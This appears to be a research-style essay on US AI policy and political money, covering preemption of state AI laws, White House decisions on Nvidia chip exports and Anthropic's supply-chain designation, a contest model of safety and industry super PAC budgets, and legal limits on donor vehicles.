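The Obernolte and Trahan draft would have suspended state AI laws for three years, compared with the ten years the House voted for in 2025. Supporters can argue that a short term gives companies one set of rules while Congress learns what works. When the term ends, however, the status quo would favor the industry's opponents, because states would recover their powers unless Congress acted. The industry would have to get another law passed, while its opponents would only have to block it.

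That protection is weaker if Congress tends to renew such provisions, as it did with most of the Patriot Act's temporary surveillance powers. If the chance of renewal is the same each time, the expected length of the ban is:

expected length = 3 years ÷ (1 − r)

Here r is the chance that Congress renews the ban when it expires. If r is 50 percent, the ban's expected length is six years, and if r is 80 percent, it is fifteen years.

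At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia objected to the three-year provision, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Trahan's early rewrite of the bill supports his point.

A fixed threshold makes the problem worse. Like SB 1047's $100 million threshold, the FRONTIER Act's will miss equally capable models as training becomes more efficient. If the ban on state laws also protected developers below the threshold, neither the states nor the federal government would have rules for them. States could bring back their old laws when the ban ended, but their legislators would have had little reason to write new ones in the meantime.

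A one-year ban would follow the technology more closely, but Congress would have to renew it every year, and the companies that wanted it for certainty would get very little. A federal floor avoids the choice of how long a ban should last, because states never lose the power to go further. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, told the panel that differing state definitions and duties are hardest on small businesses, and that the aim is a "harmonized national approach". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would leave states with less reason to add their own. This would give Schruers much of the consistency he wants, but his members might not accept rules that strict.

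Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected some federal movement, but perhaps not a broad law. If they are right, a three-year ban could not begin before December 2027. In Forethought's fastest scenario, AI research would be fully automated by about then.

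## Decisions made by the White House and security agencies

Congress may not pass a broad AI law for a year or more, but a president can change some AI policies within weeks. On 8 December 2025 Donald Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell a more powerful AI chip, the H200, to China. The Commerce Department published the rule allowing the sales 38 days later. Some people who expect very fast AI progress think that presidents, defence officials and intelligence officials will make most of the important decisions. If they are right, much of the money spent on congressional races supports people who will make few of those decisions.

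### Why fast progress might shift power to the president

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He thought AI might be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and that officials would then treat it much as they had treated the atomic bomb. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of advanced AI project by 2027 or 2028. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a small committee of government officials and company executives decides whether to slow AI development.

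Legislators need months to agree on a text, mostly in public, while a president can act alone on classified intelligence that few legislators have seen. Congress has already given agencies wide powers over exports and government purchasing, which they can apply to AI without another vote.

A donor who can reach the president has only one person to persuade. In the four-stage example, raising the odds at one stage from 50 to 80 percent adds 3.75 percentage points to a bill's chance of becoming law, while the same increase in the odds that a president will sign an order adds 30 points.

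However, executive decisions are easier to undo than laws. Suppose the order would last one year and the law ten. A 30-point increase in the chance of the order then adds 0.3 expected years of the policy, and a 3.75-point increase in the chance of the law adds 0.375, so the law is slightly better. If AI is moving so fast that only the first year matters, the order is worth eight times as much.

### What Trump did without Congress

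Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after Congress had twice declined to override state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge those laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws such as Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

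By late November 2026, neither the task force nor the commission's theory had produced a court ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that the president has no authority to cancel state laws. The threat of a lawsuit may still have had an effect. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while xAI and the Justice Department were suing the state, though businesses had been asking for changes since 2024. In March, the White House asked Congress for a law overriding state rules, which suggests it did not expect the order to be enough.

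Trump moved faster after the summer's AI break-ins. On 25 September, after meeting Xi Jinping, his administration announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, Axios reported that month. Four days later, he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. In October, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force.

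The president acted before any bill responding to the break-ins had become law. But the accord is voluntary, and the government cannot fine a company for ignoring it. Legislators might decide that the companies are already policing themselves, or they might build on the promise of an external auditor by passing a law that requires one, as the FRONTIER Act would.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

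The government has much more power over an AI company when it uses a law that Congress has already passed. In March 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The dispute began because Anthropic insisted on limits to how the government could use its models and publicly criticised the government's position, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The designations let the department stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

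Anthropic challenged both designations, with different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under her ruling, the Pentagon can choose another supplier but may not turn a contract dispute into a wider campaign against the company.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority read this law as covering a supplier with no hostile intent. The judges asked only whether the defence secretary's decision was reasonable, and they resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because the case concerned national security. The dissenting judge thought that both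 laws required malice.

The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic for speaking out, while the appeals court's majority attributed the order to the company's refusal of a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. By mid-November Anthropic was challenging the appeals ruling. Unless that challenge succeeds, the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader measures.

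Anthropic's political spending did not protect it, even though its lobbying budget was growing fast and it had made its first gift to Public First Action the month before. More lobbying might not have helped either, because the company was refusing something the department wanted. Its lawsuits achieved more by removing one of the two designations.

The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that, after the appeals ruling, agencies could use the same power against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's plans. A developer that earns a lot from defence contracts would then have a strong reason to drop its restrictions, without Congress ever debating them.

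### How money reaches the executive branch

Trump cannot run for president again, so companies can no longer seek influence with him by funding his re-election. They can still spend money in other ways, and the public learns much less about some of these than about super PACs.

| Kind of spending | Example | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Gift to an inaugural committee | Meta and Amazon each gave $1 million for Trump's second inauguration | Names of donors who gave $200 or more, within 90 days of the inauguration |
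| Gift to a presidential project | Nvidia's $25 million for the White House ballroom | Often nothing unless the donor, the White House or a leaker reveals it |
| Fundraising dinner | A $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club | Donations to a party or super PAC, but not what the guests discussed |
| Work under a government contract | Salesforce's Army contract, worth up to $5.6 billion | The value of most unclassified contracts |
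| Hiring a former official | A lobbyist who used to work at the Commerce Department | Senior government jobs that a registered lobbyist held in the past 20 years |
| Lobbying executive officials | Quarterly reports by Nvidia or Anthropic | Total spending, subjects and agencies, but not the names of the officials |

The ballroom is the best-documented recent example, because someone leaked the donor list to the *Washington Post* in October 2026. The list recorded $333 million in gifts, with $25 million each from Nvidia and Apple, $22 million from Google, $10 million from Microsoft, and $5 million each from Amazon and Meta, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump White House ballroom donor list revealed*. Google's money is connected to YouTube's legal settlement with Trump, so it may not have been an ordinary gift.

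At least $77 million of the donations for the Trump ballroom came from donors who asked to stay anonymous. According to Fakti.bg's *Documents reveal Trump Ballroom donors*, the Trust for the National Mall, a non-profit, passes the gifts to the government under an agreement to protect donors' identities as far as the law allows. Companies with federal contracts, or their executives, gave about half of the total. Federal election law bars contractors from giving to candidates and super PACs, but that ban does not cover donations for a building.

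The *Post* did not show that any gift bought a favour. Nvidia said its support was "independent of any business interests", according to a Reuters story published by CNA, *Nvidia, Apple each gave $25 million for Trump's ballroom, Washington Post reports*.

Lobbying reports also omit some of the most important conversations. A person generally counts as a lobbyist for a client only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time for that client over three months. A chief executive who visits the president several times a year therefore doesn't have to register. The disclosure law doesn't count contacts with most career officials as lobbying, although these officials often draft the details of a rule. No law requires the White House to publish its visitor list.

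### How Nvidia won the H200 decision

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits, but in April 2025 the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to export it too. Nvidia later recorded a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and purchase commitments, according to YAC News' *Trump approved Nvidia China chip sales after intelligence warning* (2026), whose timeline is based on company filings and news reports.

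Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had rarely visited Washington before 2025. Expansión's *De los chips para China a su regreso a Nvidia* (2026) reports that he first met Trump that January, that he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago in April, and that the government reconsidered some of its restrictions after the dinner. But the H20 licence requirement also took effect in April. The administration reversed the requirement in July, after Huang met Trump at the White House. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China.

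Nvidia committed its $25 million to the ballroom in October 2025, between the H20 and H200 decisions, and asked for anonymity. YAC News found no evidence of an agreement linking the money to either decision, and no official has alleged one.

That autumn Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wanted the annual defence bill to include his Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. The White House supported Nvidia, and the provision was dropped from the bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

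Huang met Trump privately in the week before the 8 December announcement, according to Patria.cz's *Vítězství pro Nvidii*, a Czech summary of Bloomberg and CNBC reports. Trump said Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the money.

Access was one reason for the decision. Another, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, was that some officials had come to believe that selling China an older generation of chips would weaken its efforts to build its own. Nvidia had also asked to sell the newer Blackwell chips, but Trump never agreed. Huang's relationship with the president seems to have helped most with a request that officials already had an argument for approving.

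The rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced the Commerce Department's presumption of refusing licence applications for these chips with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, a company could ship to China no more than half as many chips as it shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

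Nvidia also used its access to influence the licence terms. According to Semafor reporting summarised in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, told more than a dozen officials on a January call that he was in a meeting with Trump and Huang about the exports, and added, "He wants this to go fast." Officials wanted sellers to vet anyone who bought more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia pushed to raise the threshold to tens of thousands. The Commerce Department said that agencies routinely work with companies on licence conditions.

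The approval was slow to produce sales. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Beijing was restricting imports to encourage Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China.

Even that short period of sales could have justified a large gift. After the government's 25 percent, $1.8 billion remains. If half of that was profit, Nvidia earned $900 million, and a $25 million gift would have paid for itself if it raised the chance of approval by 3 percentage points. The profit figure is a guess, and there is no way to tell whether the ballroom gift raised the chance at all. But with this much at stake, companies might pay for access even when they doubt that it works.

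### What the scandal reversed

On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed to be a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Huang. Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Huang said that he did not believe the former executive was a spy and that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. He accepted that other people had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

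The Commerce Department issued tighter rules on 16 November, 18 days after the first report. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Many shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries also need licences. The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. It gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

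By 3 December, congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips abroad, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

The same senator had used the same annual bill against the same company in 2025. Nvidia won that year, when few voters were following the subject, but was losing a year later, when its chief executive was testifying on national television. However, the election had also given Republicans a reason to settle the terms before they lose control of Congress, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

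The reversal is also incomplete. The H200 is less powerful than the chips that the AI Overwatch Act targets, so Trump's decision could stand under the new law, and Nvidia could resume shipments. Huang also kept his access. He resigned on 12 November and got his job back 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board.

Equipment makers also won a concession while senators were focused on Huang. An earlier version of the Match Act would have banned companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the latest text lets them do so with US permission. Eastland does not say who asked for the change, but Culpepper would expect business to do better on a detail like this than on whether Nvidia should arm China's military.

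Nvidia had used its technical knowledge in a similar way. In 2025 it told congressional staff that a proposed requirement for chipmakers to locate their chips would need entirely new technology, according to the Semafor report. A former staff member said that one committee spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices. Days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas customers to use software that can track where its chips are.

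### What Congress can still control

Congress can attach conditions to money that the president needs. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that Trump would have to sign a defence bill with almost anything in it because he wants the military spending, including money for the Iran war. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). He made that estimate before the Senate's last holdout approved the measures, so the odds are probably higher now.

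Congress can also expose private access to the White House. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee he had donated $25 million towards the ballroom and attended the Mar-a-Lago dinner. According to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. From January, Democratic chairs will decide whom to investigate, and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has promised inquiries into the administration and Nvidia's leadership.

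Presidents often get the outcome they want even when a law gives Congress a role in the decision. The Business Times describes the AI Overwatch Act as treating chip sales more like arms sales, with Congress able to block licences. Congress has never stopped an arms sale by passing a resolution of disapproval, because the president can veto the resolution. In 2019 Trump vetoed three such resolutions on sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. A firm ban on specified chips would constrain a president more than giving Congress the right to object to each sale.

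The people who enforce a ban also work for the president. Both parties say that the Commerce Department's export agency lacks experts, so a president who dislikes the new rules could weaken them by leaving the agency understaffed.

### What safety donors can offer

Safety donors, such as charities that fund policy research, lack Nvidia's means of influencing the president. Nvidia could offer a share of its revenue and an announcement of up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. Its share price also mattered to Trump, who has acknowledged that concern about a falling stock market influenced his support for Huang's return.

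Advocacy money can still pay for evidence. The day before Trump approved the H200, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that exporting the chip would reduce the American lead over China in AI computing power the following year from about ten times to at most five times. The estimate didn't change Trump's mind, but officials and legislators who wanted tighter controls a year later already had the argument and several bills. Donors can also help people with technical training take government jobs, where they may influence licence terms, though they would have less influence once the president had told everyone to hurry.

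Safety groups could also work with people the president already listens to. Many Republicans who want tight controls on China support chip limits for their own reasons, which gives safety groups allies they couldn't buy. The alliance may not extend to rules for American developers. Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren agree about chips for China, but they probably wouldn't agree on a law that slows American companies. Scott opened the Huang hearing by saying that losing the AI race "is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, used her opening statement to call for limits on AI development itself.

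Donors can also fund lawsuits. Anthropic's partial victory shows that a court can restrain an agency, but the appeals ruling shows how much judges defer to the government on national security. Lawsuits also can succeed only against unlawful decisions, and many presidential choices that safety groups dislike are legal.

Trump will be president until January 2029, so a donor who takes Forethought's fastest scenario seriously does not have time to wait for a more sympathetic president and has to work through Congress, the courts or people Trump already trusts.

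## Whether both sides' budgets grow with AI progress

The biggest donors to both AI networks have a financial stake in AI companies. Leading the Future relies mainly on OpenAI's president, his wife and Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, according to CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*. Public First's largest known donor is Anthropic. If AI advances quickly and these companies rise in value, donors to both networks can afford to give more. The effect on the value of a safety donor's dollar depends on how much each budget grows, and why.

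### A contest between two budgets

In economics, a contest is a fight in which each side spends money to improve its chance of winning a prize and doesn't get the money back if it loses. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the example of two parties that advertise to win office. Each party's chance of winning is its share of all the advertising, so a party that buys 60 percent of it has a 60 percent chance. This is the simplest case of the Tullock contest, a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980.

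If the safety side spends x and the industry side spends y, then:

safety side's chance of winning = x ÷ (x + y)

change in that chance per extra safety dollar = y ÷ (x + y)²

The second expression is the first factor in the donor's formula. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The table shows the model's results for those totals and for three ways they might grow.

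| Safety side | Industry side | Safety side's chance | Added by an extra $1 million for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| $63 million | $54 million | 53.8% | 0.39 points |
| $126 million | $108 million | 53.8% | 0.20 points |
| $63 million | $108 million | 36.8% | 0.37 points |
| $126 million | $54 million | 70.0% | 0.17 points |

If both sides' budgets double, the safety side's chance of winning stays the same, but an extra $1 million raises that chance by half as much. The policy at stake would have to become twice as valuable for the extra $1 million to do as much good as before.

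A safety donor's dollar loses much more of its effect when her own side's spending grows than when the other side's does. If only industry spending doubles, the safety side is far more likely to lose, but an extra safety dollar changes the odds almost as much as before. If only safety spending doubles, an extra safety dollar changes the odds less than half as much, because other donors have already funded most of what money can achieve.

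The same arithmetic applies to donors who hold AI shares to have more to give if AI advances quickly. Suppose $1 million in shares becomes $2 million while both networks' budgets also double. The $2 million then adds 0.39 points, the same as $1 million would have added before the doubling. The shares therefore preserve the donor's influence without increasing it, whereas $1 million kept in cash would add only half as much.

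### Why the budgets grow

In Corchón's basic model, each side weighs the cost of spending against the prize. Two equal rivals who both value the prize at V each spend a quarter of V. If the prize doubles in value, both budgets double, and the last dollar each side spends still brings back one dollar of expected value. So a donor's dollar doesn't become worth less when budgets grow because the stakes have grown, but it does when they grow only because the donors have become richer.

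Rising share prices increase the industry's financial stake in AI policy almost automatically. A rule that cost OpenAI 1 percent of its value would have cost about $3 billion in April 2025 and would cost $12.5 billion now. The harm that a safety rule prevents, however, grows only if more capable AI makes disasters more likely, worse or sooner. Many safety donors believe it does, but nobody can say whether the harm has doubled.

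The model also predicts that a side will spend more as its rival's budget grows, up to a point, and then less. If each side values winning at $234 million, equal rivals would spend $58.5 million each, close to the 2026 totals. A side's best budget is then about $38 million against a rival who spends $10 million, $58.5 million against one who spends $58.5 million, and about $37 million against one who spends $150 million.

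Leading the Future's money seems to have provoked its opponents into raising more of their own. Axios reported that Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days and that its organisers credited a backlash against pro-AI super PACs. NDTV Profit says the campaign against Alex Bores mobilised safety advocates. The industry network announced more than $140 million, and if this was partly meant to discourage rivals, it failed to do so.

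### Where the contest model goes wrong

The simple version leaves out some of the diminishing returns of a real campaign, which Tullock's fuller version allows for by raising each budget to a power below one. With a power of one half, an extra $1 million for safety adds about 0.20 points at the 2026 totals, and about 0.10 if both budgets double. One side's money may also work better than the other's. If a safety dollar did as much as $1.50 of industry money because the message is popular, an extra $1 million would add 0.37 points at the 2026 totals, and 0.18 if both budgets double. Both changes alter the starting figure, but the effect of the extra $1 million still halves when the budgets double.

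If the result depends on the gap between the budgets instead of their ratio, doubling both budgets would not halve the effect of an extra $1 million. Corchón describes models of this kind too. The gap in the 2026 totals is $9 million, and it would grow to $18 million if both sides doubled. In a gap model where an extra $1 million adds 0.40 points today, it would still add 0.39 after the doubling. The television research by Sides and colleagues gives this version some support, because it measured the effect of advertising advantages. But a $9 million lead can hardly matter as much between two billion-dollar campaigns as between the campaigns of 2026, so the real effect probably lies between what the two models predict.

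Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya found that economists can derive the ratio version from four different kinds of theoretical argument. That makes it a defensible assumption, but it isn't evidence that votes in Congress follow it.

Suppose free news coverage of the summer's AI break-ins helped the safety side as much as $100 million of advertising. An extra $1 million from a safety donor would then have added only 0.11 points instead of 0.39. But if both sides' paid budgets doubled while the coverage stayed the same, that gain would fall only to about 0.10. So in a year of heavy coverage, each dollar from a safety donor has less effect, but that effect falls less when other people's budgets grow.

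The biggest weakness is that the two networks were not competing for a single outcome. They opposed each other in several contentious primaries, but both largely withdrew from direct support in most general elections, according to Miller and colleagues. Both also spent money to help Byron Donalds in Florida, so that spending didn't cancel out. Public First outspending its rival also doesn't imply a 54 percent chance of a strong federal AI law, since such a law has to get past a filibuster and a veto. The figures of 0.39 and 0.20 are useful for showing how the value of a dollar changes, but not for estimating what a particular gift will achieve.

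### How much richer the donors have become

Donors to both networks had far more money available in November 2026 than in the spring of 2025. The table uses company valuations from funding rounds, except for Anthropic's last figure, which is its stock market value.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Fortune of each Anthropic founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to April 2025 | $300 billion | $61.5 billion | More than $1.2 billion |
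| March to May 2026 | $852 billion | $965 billion | About $8 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $1.76 trillion | About $24 billion |

OpenAI's value roughly quadrupled, while Anthropic's rose about 29-fold. If political giving followed company values, the safety side's budget would be growing much faster than the industry's. OpenAI's figures come from two Nairametrics articles, *OpenAI seeks $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) and *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic's come from IBTimes UK's *From OpenAI Rebels to $171 Billion Fortunes* (2026) and, for May, Financial Express' *$965bn valuation fuels $8bn net worth*.

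These values can also fall, partly because of politics. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion after AI shares slumped. Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says investors were worried about overspending on infrastructure and about new obstacles to data centres after the midterms. So an election defeat can leave industry donors poorer just when they have more reason to spend. Investors' mood soon improved, though. Potential buyers were valuing Anthropic at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion at the time, and two weeks later it ended its first day of trading well above that.

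Most of this wealth is in shares that the owners cannot sell yet. Sloan reports in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* that Anthropic's staff must wait up to six months to sell and its founders up to a year. But the seven founders each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. Together they received nearly $2 billion in cash before tax, about 31 times what Public First spent on the midterms.

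Anthropic's staff could matter as much as its founders. At the end of September, the staff's stock options were worth $119 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, and about $73 billion of that had vested, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's $1.5tn IPO puts seven co-founders on path to $20bn fortunes each*. Outside analysts estimated that 598 employees other than the founders hold at least $100 million each, a number Anthropic has not confirmed. If each gave $100,000, at most 0.1% of their holdings, they would raise about $60 million, almost as much as Public First spent on the midterms.

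Anthropic's shares began trading 16 days after the election, so the 2026 totals are weak evidence of how much its people will give once they can sell. The tax and campaign-finance rules on giving shares will affect how quickly any money reaches a campaign.

### Why political spending is so small

Both networks spent very little compared with what is at stake. Suppose strict rules would cost AI investors 1 percent of OpenAI's value, or $12.5 billion. In the contest model, two equal rivals with that much to gain would each spend about $3.1 billion, nearly 60 times what Leading the Future spent on the midterms. They would stop only when another $1 million raised their chance of winning by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

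Tullock noticed the same problem in 1972, when American campaigns cost about $200 million and the government controlled spending and regulation worth hundreds of billions. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that the puzzle remained in 2000. It cites an estimate that $192,000 in contributions from the sugar industry saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. If political money earned such returns, companies would give much more of it, but 40 percent of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee, and only 4 percent of such committees' contributions were near the legal limit.

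One view is that most people give to politics much as they give to charity, because they care about a cause or enjoy taking part, without expecting a financial return. Giving should then follow income. In elections for state governor between 1976 and 2000, campaign spending rose about 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in personal income, while higher government spending made no difference after accounting for income. Top executives at 12 large corporations gave about 0.05 percent of their annual pay, close to the 0.04 percent of national income that the country spent on campaigns in 2000.

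This explanation is bad news for a safety donor who expects fast AI progress, because if donors give as a form of consumption, budgets will rise with AI fortunes even if the stakes stay the same, and each dollar will do less good. If they give as an investment, budgets and stakes will rise together, and each dollar will do as much good as before. Applying the executives' 0.05 percent rate to the Anthropic founders' $166 billion gives $83 million, which is more than Public First's midterm spending. However, that rate was a share of yearly pay, and people may well give a smaller share of a fortune they can't yet sell.

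The paper is also more than 20 years old and predates super PACs. In 2000 most campaign money came from about 21 million people who gave an average of $115 each. Ansolabehere and colleagues argued that these small donors protected politicians from depending on interest groups. The AI networks don't have millions of small donors, so that protection is weaker in the races where the networks concentrate their money.

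Interest groups may also give little because campaign money achieves little. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of how contributions affect votes in Congress, and about three in four estimates showed no significant effect in the expected direction. Groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on contributions in 1997 and 1998, which suggests that they expected more from access. If so, super PAC spending is a poor guide to the industry's total political spending, because a company that gets richer may hire more lobbyists instead of buying more advertisements.

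Another explanation is that each donor hopes somebody else will pay. If 100 investors shared the $12.5 billion loss equally, each would lose $125 million. In the simplest model of a contest between groups, each investor weighs a gift against only her own loss, and the group's total spending does not grow with the number of members. If each member of the rival group also had $125 million at stake, each group would spend about $31 million, much closer to the real $54 million than $3.1 billion is. The number of investors is invented, but the example shows how an industry worth trillions could have a modest political budget without anyone being careless.

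Individual donors have already spent far more on politics in general. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, nearly four times the $117 million that the two AI networks spent together and well over twice Fairshake's $166 million. Miller and colleagues report that about $224 million of Musk's money supported Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly all the statewide races. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 raised $122 billion, about a thousand times the networks' total, so an AI company could multiply its political spending many times over and still use only a small share of what it raises.

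### Able to give and willing to give

Donors' giving fell in 2026 even as their capacity to give grew. At the end of September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking a valuation nearly five times its April 2025 level. That same week, Greg Brockman was reported to be abandoning his second gift to Leading the Future, half of the $50 million that he and his wife had promised (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his retreat to pressure from OpenAI's staff. In mid-October Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

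The industry network's fundraising had already slowed. Its lead committee took in about $50 million between August and December 2025, but only about $26 million in the first nine and a half months of 2026, while OpenAI's value was rising. The Brockmans kept giving to politics. Miller and colleagues count $50 million from the couple over the election cycle, mainly for Republican campaigns, so about half of it must have gone outside Leading the Future.

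In July, by contrast, Anthropic explained its second $20 million gift to Public First Action by pointing out that AI models, including its own, were becoming much more powerful, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. This is the most direct evidence that AI progress itself makes a donor more willing to give. But Anthropic's revenue and value were also rising quickly, and a company has reasons to present a political gift as a response to danger. Either way, the two gifts were small for a company of its size, equal to about seven and a half hours of revenue at the $47 billion a year Anthropic was earning in May.

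The personal gifts were small too. Dario Amodei's fortune was about $8 billion when he gave $1 million (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026), which is proportionally the same as a household worth $500,000 giving $63. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their Anthropic shares to philanthropy, but the pledges are not legally binding and philanthropy need not include political donations.

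A safety donor deciding when to give has to guess how much Anthropic's staff and founders will donate once they can sell their shares. Suppose they triple the safety side's budget to $189 million by the 2028 elections while the industry's grows by half, to $81 million. An extra $1 million would then add 0.11 points, compared with 0.39 now, so a gift made before the new money arrives would add about three and a half times as much. If the staff mostly leave the giving to one another, as the investors in the free-rider example did, the donor has less reason to give early.

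New money from Anthropic's staff may also go much more readily to support for transparency rules that the company backs than to support for rules that would slow it down, such as the pause on advanced development that Sanders and Casar proposed. A donor who favours a pause is in a different contest, with a much smaller budget on her own side and probably Anthropic's money against her, so each dollar she gives would lose little of its effect if Public First became rich.

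## Legal limits on spending political money quickly

A donor who wants to respond to an AI incident may find that she can't legally spend most of her money the way she wants. The rules under US law depend on the money's vehicle, the legal form through which it reaches politics, and many donors chose their vehicles years ago to save tax. The table shows the main rules for an individual donor.

| Vehicle | Cap on the gift | Lobbying | Election work | Public can see donors | Tax on the donor |
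|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, 501(c)(3) | None | Up to $1 million a year under an optional formula | Banned | No | Deduction; no tax on gains in donated shares |
| Private foundation | None | In effect banned | Banned | Yes | Smaller deduction; no tax on gains |
| Donor-advised fund | None | Only through charities it supports | Banned | No | Same as a charity |
| 501(c)(4) | None | Unlimited | Legal if it isn't the group's primary activity | Usually not | No deduction; no tax on gains |
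| Super PAC | None | Not its purpose | Unlimited, if independent of candidates | Yes | No deduction; tax on gains |
| National party committee | $44,300 a year | Not its purpose | Unlimited | Yes | No deduction; tax on gains |
| Candidate's campaign | $3,500 per election | None | The candidate decides | Yes, above $200 | No deduction; tax on gains |

The caps come from the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), and the other entries summarise the tax code and federal election law. The $3,500 cap applied until the election of 3 November 2026. The FEC adjusts it for inflation only in odd-numbered years, so someone who gives to a 2028 candidate this December won't know the exact cap until early 2027. Giving $3,500 should be safe because the cap normally only rises. The last increase applied retroactively, according to Political Law Briefing (2025). The party cap applies per calendar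 year, so a donor reacting to a December incident can give $44,300 before New Year and the new maximum in January.

### Charities, foundations and 501(c)(4) groups

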